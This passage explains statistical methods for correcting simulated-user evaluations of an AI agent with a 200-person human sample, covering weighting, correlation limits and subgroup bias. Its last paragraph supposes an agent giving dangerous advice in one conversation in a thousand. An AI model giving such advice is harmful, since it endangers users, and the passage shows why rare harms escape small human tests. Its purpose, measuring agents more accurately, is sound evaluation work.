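Setting w = 1 gives the same formula as before, and setting w = 0 removes the simulation from it. The best weight is r√(v_h/v_s)/(1 + n/N), which the developer can estimate from the paired results. It is 0.23 when the correlation is 0.2 and 0.79 when the correlation is 0.7.

| Method | Margin if r = 0.2 | Margin if r = 0.7 |
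|---|---|---|
| 200 people alone | ±6.6 points | ±6.6 points |
| Full correction (w = 1) | ±7.9 points | ±4.9 points |
| Weighted correction | ±6.5 points | ±4.8 points |

Apart from a small error in estimating the weight, the weighted version is never less precise than the human sample alone, but the gain can be tiny. With a correlation of 0.2, the 10,000 simulated runs improve precision as much as about 8 extra people would, and with a correlation of 0.7, as much as about 185 would.

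A correlation of 0.7 is also optimistic. If people succeed on 65% of tasks and simulated users on 78%, the correlation can be at most 0.72, and only if simulated users succeed on every task where people do. Chance lowers the correlation even for a perfect simulator. If the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and are the same for simulated users as for people, the correlation between a single human attempt and a single simulated one is only 0.33. Running the simulation many times on each shared task and averaging the results would cheaply raise it to 0.58.

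The method can't correct errors that don't appear in the human sample. If all 200 people are under 70 and the simulated rate is 13 points too high for them but 30 points too high for older customers, the corrected rate for older customers will still be 17 points too high. A correction measured on one version of the agent also doesn't carry over reliably to the next, so each version needs its own human results.

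Rare harms are the hardest case. If an agent gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a thousand, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 people will receive any. In that case, the developer will have no human example to compare with the simulated ones. Even if none of the 200 people receives dangerous advice, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 in a million conversations.
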